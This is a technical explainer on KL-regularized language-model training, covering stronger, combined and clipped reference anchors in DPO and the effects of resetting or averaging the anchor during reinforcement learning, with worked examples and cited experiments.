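A KL term works with any model that can assign a probability to a response, not only the base and SFT models from the trained policy's own history. If a better model exists, such as an open-weight model from another company, a developer can anchor to it. By the log-odds rule, the optimal policy inherits the anchor's preferences, so an anchor that already favors good responses needs less correction from the reward and, like a filtered anchor, allows a larger β.

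Without a reward, the optimal policy is a copy of the anchor. On-policy distillation is this case. A student model writes responses, and training lowers its KL divergence from a teacher on those responses. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward, which makes the teacher the anchor in the usual KL-regularized objective. It proves that the optimal policy does at least as well on that objective as the teacher.

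The method is mainly useful when the stronger model is too large or slow to deploy, or is stronger at only part of the job. Otherwise, a developer could usually deploy that model instead.

### How the anchor enters DPO

Most experiments with other models as anchors use DPO, which can train on preference pairs without a reward model because it treats the policy's departure from the anchor as the reward. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives this implicit reward:

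r(y) = β · log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

The anchor π₀ is the denominator, so a response earns reward only for probability it has gained relative to the anchor. DPO assumes that the better response wins a comparison with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The Z term cancels in the difference, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · (D − D₀))

Here D is the policy's log-odds for the better response over the worse one, and D₀ is the anchor's. The loss uses the anchor's probabilities only for responses already in the dataset, so a developer can compute them once, before training. This makes it practical to train a small policy with even a very large anchor. The loss uses the probabilities of whole responses, so the anchor and policy can have different tokenizers.

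Each pair's gradient has the weight σ(β · (D₀ − D)). If the policy starts from the anchor, every weight starts at 0.5. With a different anchor, the weights vary across pairs from the first step, and the pairs that the anchor ranks correctly by a wider margin than the policy does get more than 0.5. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the anchor as a data weight adjuster.

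The weights can become extreme if the two models are unrelated. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, note that log-probabilities for the same text can differ by hundreds of units between model families. If D₀ − D is −50, the pair has a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.01 and almost zero at β = 1. Training would then ignore some pairs and give others full weight, for reasons that may have little to do with their quality.

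### Four pairings of policy and anchor

The main study of stronger anchors is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024). They started with two 7-billion-parameter supervised models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs of model-written responses scored by GPT-4. For each model, they used its starting version as the anchor, then each of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

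They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Before DPO, the Mistral model scored 7.57, Tulu scored 8.50, the stronger Mistral scored 20.55, and Llama 3 scored 34.40. The table shows the scores after training. A dash marks a setting they did not run, and "failed" means the model's output degenerated.

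| β | Mistral, own anchor | Mistral, stronger Mistral | Mistral, Llama 3 | Tulu, own anchor | Tulu, stronger Mistral | Tulu, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | failed | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | failed | 9.16 |
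| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | failed | failed | 3.29 |

At the best β for each anchor, the Mistral model reached 16.25 with its own anchor, 20.25 with the stronger Mistral and 15.37 with Llama 3. Tulu reached 10.46 with its own anchor and 11.17 with Llama 3. With the stronger Mistral, it fell to 7.85, below its score before training.

With 804 prompts, a win rate of about 10 percent has a standard error of roughly one point. The Mistral model's gain of 4.0 points from the stronger Mistral is about twice the standard error of the difference. The effects of switching to Llama 3, +0.7 for Tulu and −0.9 for Mistral, are within sampling error.

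The one clear success also looks a lot like distillation. The trained Mistral model scored 20.25, about the same as its anchor, which is the same size and which a developer could have used directly. At β = 10, a pair's weight falls below 1 percent once the policy's log-odds exceed the anchor's by 0.5, so the preference data can do little more than raise the policy's log-odds to the anchor's. The run at β = 10 still scored 18.74, so most of the improvement probably came from the anchor.

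### Does shared ancestry explain the pattern?

Liu and colleagues suggest that an anchor has to be similar enough to the policy to be compatible with it. They say this could explain why the stronger Mistral helped the Mistral model, since both come from the same base model, and why Llama 3 helped Tulu, which is built on Llama 2. They call for better tools to measure similarity.

Four pairings can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. If each policy were equally likely to do better with either anchor, both would do better with their relative one time in four. The Llama half of the pattern rests on the differences of 0.7 and 0.9 points, and Llama 3 is a distant relative of Tulu, with ten times the parameters and a different tokenizer. The better evidence is Tulu's failure with the stronger Mistral, where three of the five runs degenerated. But Tulu was also the more fragile model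 with its own anchor, so the failure may be partly due to Tulu itself. A proper test would hold the policy fixed and compare anchors of similar strength but different ancestry, with several runs at each β.

Later evidence suggests that an anchor's size can also make it a poor match. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) distilled experts into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. On one set of tasks, on-policy distillation recovered at least 96 percent of the experts' performance when the experts were the student's size, but only 73 percent when the experts had 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on the larger experts' outputs recovered 99 percent, but performance on other tasks dropped 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for on-policy distillation. The experiment had no reward, so it bears only indirectly on anchors.

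Ancestry may also matter for the reward. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) rewards the student with λ · log [teacher/anchor], where the teacher is a strong model, and uses a KL term to keep the student close to the anchor. The optimal policy is proportional to anchor^(1−λ) · teacher^λ. At λ = 1 the anchor cancels and the student copies the teacher, while a larger λ pushes the student past the teacher, further from the anchor. When the teacher is larger than the student, the paper suggests using the teacher's own model from before reinforcement learning as the anchor. The ratio then isolates what reinforcement learning changed, but computing it requires running a second large model.

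### Tuning β separately for each anchor

The best β was 0.01 to 0.02 when a model was its own anchor and 1.0 when it had a suitable stronger one. Comparing anchors at a single β can therefore overstate or understate the stronger anchor's advantage. For the Mistral model, the stronger Mistral anchor appears to beat the model's own anchor by 5.6 points at β = 0.1 but by only 0.9 at β = 0.01. With each anchor at its best β, the gap is 4.0 points. The ranking of base and SFT anchors also depended on β.

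The supervised models needed a small β because they ranked the training pairs badly. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the better response the higher probability in only 43.5 percent of validation pairs, worse than chance. After DPO with itself as the anchor, it did so in 49.5 percent at β = 0.1, 60.5 percent at 0.01 and 70.4 percent at 0.005. But a small β also made the probabilities of a few tokens extreme, above all the token that ends a response, and answers at β = 0.01 were about 75 percent longer than before training. A model doesn't have to move as far from an anchor that ranks the pairs better, so β can be larger.

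In one published comparison, a poorly tuned β made DPO look worse than ORPO, a method without an anchor. Zephyr, an earlier DPO model built on Mistral 7B, used β = 0.1 and scored 13.42, while ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. With β = 0.01, however, DPO scored 16.25.

Anchors should therefore be compared after a separate search over β for each, on a logarithmic grid that runs up to at least 1 for the stronger ones. Liu and colleagues fairly tried five values for each anchor, but they picked the best ones by AlpacaEval 2 score, which inflates every anchor's result a little. Choosing β on separate validation prompts avoids this. The β values don't transfer to reinforcement learning with a reward model, whose scores may be on a different scale.

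### A later version of the same model

A developer can get a stronger and closely related anchor by training the SFT model once, then restarting from the SFT model with the trained version as the anchor. When Liu and colleagues tried this with the Mistral model, the best second run, again at β = 1.0, scored 16.75, against 16.24 for its anchor.

Pan and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. The first round used either DPO or SimPO, which has no anchor. The second round always used DPO and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 39.3 after the second round but 35.2 after training for twice as long against the original anchor. The best β rose again, from 0.005–0.05 with the SFT anchor to 0.05–0.2 with the trained one.

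In theory, the second run should add very little. Both runs learn the same implicit reward from the same pairs, so their effects add up, as they do when one scorer both filters the data and supplies the reward. A run at β = 0.005 followed by one at β = 0.05 has the same optimum as a single run at about β = 0.0045. Because the optimum hardly changes, any real gain probably comes from how the new weights affect training. The trained anchor also carries forward any bias in the preference labels.

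Even a much better anchor ranks many pairs wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the log-odds of three versions of Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback pairs. The strongest version, already trained on preferences, still favored the worse response in about 45 percent of the pairs. Suppose the anchor's log-odds for the better response are −3, the policy's are −1 and β is 1. The policy still prefers the worse response, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12.

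The proposed remedy replaces D₀ with zero whenever it is negative, so the anchor applies only to pairs that it ranks correctly. This gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent over DPO. However, it removes the anchor's restraint on pairs where the anchor and the labels disagree, which is risky if the labels are noisy. A small β reduces the original problem without changing the loss. At β = 0.01, the same pair has a weight of 0.495.

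### Combining several anchors

If several models are good at different things, a developer can penalize divergence from all of them:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · Σₖ αₖ · KL(π ‖ πₖ)

The weights αₖ add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product, so the separate penalties collapse into a penalty toward one combined anchor, the normalized geometric average:

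π_G(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ · … / F

F makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is π_G(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Its log-odds between two responses are the weighted average of the anchors' log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Training doesn't need to compute F, because the penalty on a sampled response is the weighted average of the separate penalties.

If the divergence is reversed, as in a BC loss on samples from each model, the combined anchor is the arithmetic average α₁ · π₁(y) + α₂ · π₂(y) + …, the same kind of mixture as a dataset with several contributors.

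Le and colleagues had proposed a third formula a year earlier. They considered the exact solution too difficult, so they maximized a lower bound on the objective instead, which gives a harmonic average, 1 / (α₁/π₁(y) + α₂/π₂(y) + …). The table compares the three formulas for a prompt with two possible responses and two equally weighted models. Model A gives the good response a probability of 0.30.

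| Model B's probability of the good response | Geometric | Harmonic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| One in a million | 0.0007 | 0.000002 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The geometric average removes a response if any model with a positive weight gives it zero probability, and a very low probability can have nearly the same effect. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.2, the optimal policy anchored to model A alone would give the good response a probability of 0.98. If the anchor is instead the geometric average of models A and B, and model B gives that response a probability of one in a million, the optimal probability falls to 0.09.

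Lowering model B's weight to 0.1 helps, but the combined anchor still gives the good response a probability of only 0.10. The effect is stronger for long responses, because the models' log-probabilities differ more. If model B gives one response a log-probability 100 lower than model A does, and the two agree about the alternatives, a weight of 0.1 still divides that response's odds by about 22,000. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem when several teachers train one student.

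The same property can reduce flaws. If model A pads its answers with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.001, their geometric average pads with probability 0.09 and their arithmetic average with probability 0.45. The geometric average therefore suits models that share the skills a developer wants but have different bad habits. The arithmetic average is better for models with different skills, though it also keeps each model's faults.

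### Clipping a distant anchor

Le and colleagues found that adding an anchor from another family could make training diverge. They limit the damage by clipping the log-probability of each added anchor to a band around that of the policy's starting model:

(1 + ε) · log π₁(y) ≤ log πₖ(y) ≤ (1 − ε) · log π₁(y)

If the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −200 and ε is 0.05, the other anchor's value has to lie between −210 and −190. The width ε varies by response, up to a limit ε_max, and is larger for responses to which the anchors assign low probability. The weights αₖ also adjust automatically to favor anchors with larger log-odds between the two responses, in either direction, so a confidently wrong anchor gains influence.

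They tested the clipping on a small, difficult dataset with a Llama 2 policy. The added anchor was either another version of Llama or a Mistral model. The table shows how often the trained implicit reward ranked new pairs correctly, averaged over five runs.

| ε_max | Llama added | Mistral added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own anchor only) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
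| No clipping | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Without clipping, the anchor from another family did worst, as the ancestry explanation predicts, but with moderate clipping it did best. A distant anchor may therefore contain more information that is new to the policy, as long as something limits its extreme values.

On three larger datasets, adding the Mistral anchor to the Llama policy raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while adding the Llama anchor to the Mistral policy raised it by about 1 point or less. With three anchors, average scores on six standard benchmarks were about 1 point higher than with DPO for each of three starting models.

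All these runs used β = 0.1, well above the best value Liu and colleagues found when a model served as its own anchor. The DPO baseline may therefore have been undertuned, and part of the gain may come from β. The accuracy figures also measure the implicit reward, which is a weak guide to the text a policy writes. For the Mistral model at β = 0.01, the implicit reward ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked only 60.5 percent correctly.

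### Assigning each prompt to one model

Another option is to choose one model for each prompt, so that a model lacking a skill doesn't constrain the policy on prompts that need it. Recent language models have been distilled this way, without a reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then merging them into a single student by selecting the teacher according to the type of task. Choosing the anchor this way would also work for a KL term in reinforcement learning, as long as the developer can tell which expert suits each prompt.

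Expert models for different fields may score the same response more similarly than one would expect. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following scored the same student responses, and their log-probabilities differed by an average of only 0.126 nats per token.

Differences in scale remain even when each prompt has only one teacher. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) points out that experts from different reinforcement learning pipelines give feedback with different spreads, and it normalizes the feedback in each field so that no expert counts for more just because its numbers are larger. A developer who assigns prompts to different anchors will probably also need a separate β for each anchor.

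## What replacing the anchor during training does to the solution

The anchors described so far stay fixed for a whole run, but a developer can also replace the anchor during training, usually with a copy of the policy being trained. GRPO, as originally described, trains in stages and makes the latest policy the new anchor after each stage. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature overlooked. Replacing the anchor changes the optimum that training heads toward, and we can derive how with a little algebra.

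### Exact rounds add up

Suppose the developer uses hard resets, and training reaches the exact optimum before each one. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second round uses π₁ as its anchor:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

Every round multiplies by the same exponential, so after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β)

Training for T rounds at strength β, with each round anchored to the previous round's solution, has the same optimum as a single round from the original anchor at strength β/T. For example, four rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.125. If β changes between rounds, the reciprocals of its values add up to the reciprocal of the equivalent single-round strength, as they did for the repeated DPO runs.

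The table continues the example of a good response with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, at β = 0.5.

| Original anchor's probability of the good response | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.000007 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

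Average reward never falls from one exact round to the next. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that as 1/β increases, average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, which can't be negative. In the 0.05 row, the gains are 0.23, 0.46, 0.21 and 0.04. They are largest when good and bad responses are about equally common and shrink once nearly every response is good.

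Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, compare the result with best-of-K sampling, which draws K responses from the original anchor and keeps the best. With a fixed anchor, even a perfectly trained policy can lose this comparison. At p = 0.05 and β = 0.5 it succeeds 28 percent of the time, while the best of eight anchor samples succeeds 34 percent of the time. After T exact rounds, the policy's average reward falls short of best-of-K by at most

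β · log K / T

After T rounds, the final policy maximizes average reward minus β/T times its divergence from the original anchor. Best-of-K sampling diverges from that anchor by at most log K, so its average reward can exceed the final policy's by at most (β/T) log K. For K = 8 and β = 0.5, this limit is 1.04 after one round, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 0.10 after ten.

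### What resets leave unchanged

The zero in the first row of the table stays zero because each round multiplies the anchor's probability by a finite factor. Resets therefore help only if the anchor gives the good response some probability. If that probability starts at p and the good response's reward is 1 higher than the bad one's, the good response becomes the more likely of the two once the number of rounds exceeds β · log[(1 − p)/p]. At β = 0.5, this takes two rounds for p = 0.05, four for p = 0.001 and seven for p = 10⁻⁶.

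The last of these figures is mostly theoretical, because the formula assumes that each round reaches its optimum, and training can't do that when it almost never samples the good response.

Like a smaller β, resets preserve the anchor's relative probabilities for responses that earn the same reward, so they can't remove a habit that doesn't affect the reward. If a habit such as padding raises the reward by 0.1, one round at β = 0.5 multiplies its odds by 1.2 and ten rounds multiply them by 7.4, so the effects of errors in the reward accumulate along with those of its correct preferences.

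### When the value of an action depends on later actions

The β/T rule assumes that the reward of a response is fixed. In a task with many steps, the value of an action depends on what the policy does next, and the policy improves from round to round. Hu and colleagues built their method, conservative policy iteration, around this. It starts with the behavior policy as the anchor and repeats two steps:

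1. Estimate Qₜ, the value of each action if the current policy πₜ takes over afterwards.
2. Find the policy that maximizes the average of Qₜ minus β times its divergence from πₜ, and make it the next policy and the next anchor.

Multiplying the rounds together gives

π_T(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((Q₀ + Q₁ + … + Q_{T−1})/β)

This is one round at strength β/T, with the average of all the value estimates in place of the reward. Averaging also reduces the effect of noise in any one estimate. Hu and colleagues note that Politex, an earlier algorithm for online learning, uses the same update.

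The changing values matter when a good route passes through a state where the anchor performs badly. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. Door A always gives a reward of 0.5. Door B leads to a room where the right move earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The behavior policy picks each door half the time but makes the right move in the room only 20 percent of the time, so its expected reward from door B is 0.2. Conservative policy iteration at β = 0.5 gives these results.

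| Round | Value of door B to the current policy | Probability of choosing door B | Probability of the right move in the room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.82 | over 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the first round the policy moves away from door B, because the behavior policy acts poorly after going through it. Once the policy has learned what to do in the room, door B becomes the better choice, which is the stitching that the maze tasks require. After a single round based on the behavior policy's values, the policy earns 0.55 at β = 0.5 and can't earn more than about 0.60 at any β. With a very small β, it settles on door A and earns 0.5. If the behavior policy stays the anchor but the values are updated for the trained policy, the policy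 levels off at 0.59 for β = 0.5.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues prove that conservative policy iteration converges to the best policy within the support of the data, meaning the best policy that only ever takes actions the behavior policy might have taken in the same situation. For some value of β, after t rounds and in every situation,

best value within the support − value of πₜ ≤ √(2 · log|A| / t) / (1 − γ)²

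Here |A| is the number of possible actions and γ is the discount on later rewards. The error shrinks as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The theorem describes where the process leads but is a poor guide to how long it takes. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10, so the theorem's upper bound on the error gives no information until it falls below 10 at round 278. The bound reaches 1 after about 28,000 rounds. Actual convergence can be much faster, as in the doors example.

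The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with exact values and an exact solution in every round. It also requires a suitable β, which in the standard argument grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds.

The theorem's rate also comes from a lemma about a process that starts from a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, while the algorithm starts from the behavior policy. The log|A| in the formula is the most that any policy can diverge from a uniform one. For a start at the behavior policy, the usual argument would replace it with log(1/p), where p is the lowest probability the behavior policy gives the best action in any situation. With two actions and p = 0.001, this quantity is 6.9 instead of 0.69, so the same guarantee takes ten times as many rounds. As p approaches zero, it grows without bound, which is the support limit again.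 The theorem's conclusion still holds, but convergence is slower when the demonstrations rarely contain the best action.

Hu and colleagues checked the theorem in small grid worlds, where refining the anchor found the best route at every β they tried, even with data from a policy that mostly moved away from the goal. In larger problems, neural networks take only a limited number of gradient steps in each round and don't reach the exact optimum, so some probability can shift to actions outside the data. The next anchor then includes those actions, and the next penalty no longer discourages them. Without further fixes, this process does badly in practice.

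#### The connection to mirror descent

Each step of gradient descent follows the slope of the objective, with a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance. With the KL divergence, each step multiplies the current probabilities by an exponential of the reward, with step size 1/β, which is what a round of resets does. Training with a fixed anchor amounts to a single step from the original policy, and each reset begins another. This connection lets us use the large convergence theory of mirror descent, from which Hu and colleagues take their rate.

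### Rounds that stop short of the optimum

Zhang and Zhang extend the theory to rounds that end early. Their algorithm, GGPO, uses a fact about the optimum. When a round is complete, the quantity

r(y) − β · log[π(y)/anchor(y)]

is the same for every response to a prompt. GGPO samples several responses to each prompt and trains the policy to make this quantity equal across them. Its loss is zero only when they all agree, so the loss also measures how much of the round remains unfinished.

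Let L be the average loss over T rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward falls short of best-of-K sampling from the original anchor by at most

β · log K / T + (a constant) · √(β · L)

More rounds of resetting the anchor shrink only the first term. The second depends on how well training solves each round. The constant is finite only if the policy that generated the samples gives enough probability to the responses that matter. The result also describes a policy nobody would deploy, one that picks a round at random for each prompt and answers with that round's model.

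A second theorem, for rewards of 0 or 1, compares the final policy with any target whose success rate on each prompt is at most C times the original policy's. With enough rounds and new prompts, the final policy's success rate comes within a chosen margin of the target's, apart from an error due to imperfect training. Best-of-K sampling is such a target with C = K, so one response from the trained policy can be nearly as good as the best of K from the original. The theorem does not guarantee any improvement on prompts where the original policy never succeeds, because the target's success rate there is also zero.

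The theorem's practical contribution is a bound on the harm from imperfect rounds. At a fixed β, the bound multiplies the error from each round by a factor that grows with the square of T, the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rounds can therefore quadruple the harm from the same per-round error, so a longer run needs more accurate rounds.

The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. It requires β to be at least 2H + 1, where H is the maximum response length in tokens. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens, β would be at least 2,001, and each round would raise the odds of a correct answer by 0.05 percent. Raising the success rate from 5 percent to 50 percent would take about 5,900 rounds. Zhang and Zhang used β = 0.01 in their experiments, and they note that the theorem's settings are not necessarily the best ones.

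### Why resets are more than a smaller β

Regularly replacing the anchor made GGPO much more accurate than keeping it fixed. The β/T rule can't explain this gain. At β = 0.01 and with rewards of 0 or 1, one exact round would already multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so further rounds could add almost nothing. Real training differs from exact rounds in several ways that make resets more useful.

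Rounds end before they reach their optimum. Suppose each round at β = 0.5 completes only half of the intended change in log-odds, 1 instead of 2. After three rounds, the good response in the 0.05 row has a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for exact rounds. The effective strength after T rounds is β/(f · T), where f is the fraction of each round that training completes. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the time between resets as well as on β.

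A fixed anchor also pulls harder as the policy moves away, as NVIDIA's researchers found in their long runs. According to Zhang and Ba, the gradient of the KL term near the anchor is approximately proportional to the distance between the policy's parameters and the anchor's. The KL gradient therefore grows until it cancels the reward gradient, and progress stops. A smaller β postpones this but makes the term almost useless early in training, when the two models are close together. A reset returns the distance to zero, so a developer can use a β strong enough to matter at every stage without limiting where the policy ends up.

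Resets can also provide better samples. This matters most for methods that draw responses from the anchor, weight them by reward and fine-tune on them, like the one in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. If the anchor gives a good response with probability 0.001, 64 samples contain at least one for only 6 percent of prompts. Changing β cannot supply the good examples missing for the other 94 percent. If each round reached its exact optimum at β = 0.5, the figure would rise to 38 percent after one reset and 97 percent after two. Improvement would be slower in practice, because most prompts have no good example in the first round and can improve only through what the model learns from other prompts. Ordinary online reinforcement learning benefits less from resets, because it samples from the latest policy whether or not the anchor moves.

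Another reason to refresh the anchor in GGPO is that its update gives more weight to correct responses whose probability has grown least since the last reset. A small β doesn't weaken this effect. If the natural log of the growth differs by 5 between two correct responses, the one that grew less gets about 148 times the weight of the other. Copying the policy into the anchor makes their weights equal again.

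### Averaged anchors limit speed

A soft update moves the anchor a little at a time, so there are no separate rounds to multiply together. Zhang and Ba analyze it by tracking the lag, the distance between the trained policy's weights and the anchor's. After each training step, the anchor's weights become η times their old value plus (1 − η) times the policy's weights. An η of 0.99 moves the anchor 1 percent of the way toward the policy.

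Consider a single direction in the space of parameters. Let g be the reward gradient in that direction, α the step size and λ the curvature, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the parameters move that way. Zhang and Ba assume that g and λ change slowly and that the two models are close. Each step then adds αg to the policy's position and subtracts αβλ times the lag, and the lag follows

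new lag = (η − αβλ) · lag + αg

If the lag settles, the old and new values are equal, which gives

lag = αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

The policy's speed is αg − αβλ · lag. Substituting the settled lag gives

speed = αg · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

Without a KL term the policy would move at speed αg, so with the term it keeps moving at a fixed fraction of that speed. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the fraction is 0.01/0.02, or one half. The table shows other values of η at the same αβλ, with distances in free steps. A free step is the distance the policy would cover in one step without a KL term.

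| η | Settled lag | Speed as a share of free speed | Distance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 91% | 9,100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 1 (fixed anchor) | 100 | 0% | 100 |

A fixed anchor stops the policy once it has moved as far as 100 steps without an anchor would take it. Any averaged anchor slows the policy but lets it keep moving for as long as the reward gradient points the same way. The slowing is greatest in high-curvature directions, where changes alter the model's output most. At η = 0.99, the policy moves at 91 percent of its unanchored speed in a direction with a tenth of the reference curvature, and at 9 percent in one with ten times the reference curvature.

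In the same model, if αβλ = 0.01 and the developer hard-resets the anchor every 160 steps, the policy averages half its free speed, the same as with an averaged anchor at η = 0.99. With resets, the policy moves at full speed just after each one and slows to a fifth of that just before the next, while with the averaged anchor its speed stays steady. If the rounds are long enough for the policy to stop, each covers the distance of 100 free steps, and T rounds cover T times that distance. A fixed anchor with β/T would stop the policy at the same place, in agreement with the rule for exact rounds.

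The lag settles only if the factor η − αβλ lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. The binding condition is

αβλ_max < 1 + η

where λ_max is the largest curvature. If αβλ_max is below η, the lag approaches its settled value smoothly. Between η and 1 + η, it overshoots in the steepest directions and swings back and forth as it settles. Above 1 + η, the swings grow and training becomes unstable. A larger β or step size brings a run closer to this limit.

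The anchor's update schedule matters as much as the coefficient η. Zhang and Ba use η = 0.99 but update the anchor only once every 10 steps, which is roughly equivalent to η = 0.999 at every step. With αβλ = 0.01, the policy would then move at about 9 percent of its free speed, compared with 50 percent if they updated the anchor at every step. The actual figure for their runs is hard to calculate because the analysis assumes plain gradient steps, and they trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient.

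## How often to replace the anchor, and what the experiments found

Schedules for replacing the anchor differ in what the developer copies, in whether the optimizer keeps its memory of earlier gradients, and in cost.

### Schedules in use

The simplest schedule is a hard reset, which copies the trained policy's weights into the anchor after a fixed number of steps. DeepSeek does this because a run of thousands of steps can take the policy far from its first anchor, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the style of R1-Zero, it replaced the anchor every 400 steps, with β at 0.001. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so each anchor was used for 204,800 responses.

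Copying the weights into the anchor adds almost no overhead, because the program already has to run the anchor to compute the KL term. DeepSeek's software loads the anchor for this pass and then moves it out of GPU memory. A hard reset doesn't have to clear the optimizer's state either. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and Zhang and Zhang's GGPO procedure leaves these averages unchanged when it copies the weights.

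In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA researchers reset the anchor only when validation scores dropped sharply or stopped rising. They also tracked the KL divergence, the variety of the output and the length of responses. At each reset, they copied a recent snapshot of the policy into the anchor and cleared the optimizer's running averages. This schedule requires regular validation runs and someone to monitor training. The choice of snapshot matters because copying the latest weights just after scores collapse makes the collapsed policy the new anchor.

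Adam moves each parameter by the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. On the first step after clearing these averages, both come from a single gradient, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and every parameter moves by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. A developer who clears the optimizer should probably start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually over the next few dozen steps.

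A soft update, at every step or every few steps, leaves the optimizer unchanged. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses α for the share of the policy's weights in each new anchor, so its α is 1 − η in Zhang and Ba's notation. A soft update needs no more storage than a fixed anchor, but the program has to bring the two sets of weights together for each update. In DPO it also takes more computation, because the anchor has to run throughout training instead of only once beforehand.

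In some algorithms, such as Zhang and Zhang's OAPL, the policy that generates each new set of responses also becomes the anchor for training on them. This can save a forward pass, because the program can record each token's probability during generation. The recorded values are slightly off, since generation and training often use different code and numerical precision.

Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 (2025) also took the current model as its anchor at each iteration. Moonshot reset the optimizer each time, reasoning that a new anchor creates a new optimization problem. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 (2023) in successive rounds, collecting new human preference data along the way. Most rounds used reward-ranked fine-tuning, and Meta added PPO only toward the end. The main cost of Meta's approach is the new human ratings. Both projects replaced the anchor repeatedly at scale,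 but neither tested the schedule.

The most thorough way to replace the anchor is to discard the trained policy's weights as well. The developer samples responses from the trained policy, filters them, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on those that pass. The developer then uses that model as both the new starting point and the new anchor, and resets the optimizer state. DeepSeek did something similar for DeepSeek-R1. It fine-tuned its base model for two or three epochs on about 800,000 examples, many of them reasoning from an earlier version of R1, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Creating the supervised data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for training R1.

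Self-distillation copies a model's behavior but not its weights, so it can remove quirks that the filter catches. Like other distillation, it also tends to lose rare skills. If a strategy appears in 1 of 1,000 responses and the developer keeps four responses per prompt, the examples for a given prompt include it only 0.4 percent of the time.

### How far the anchor trails the policy

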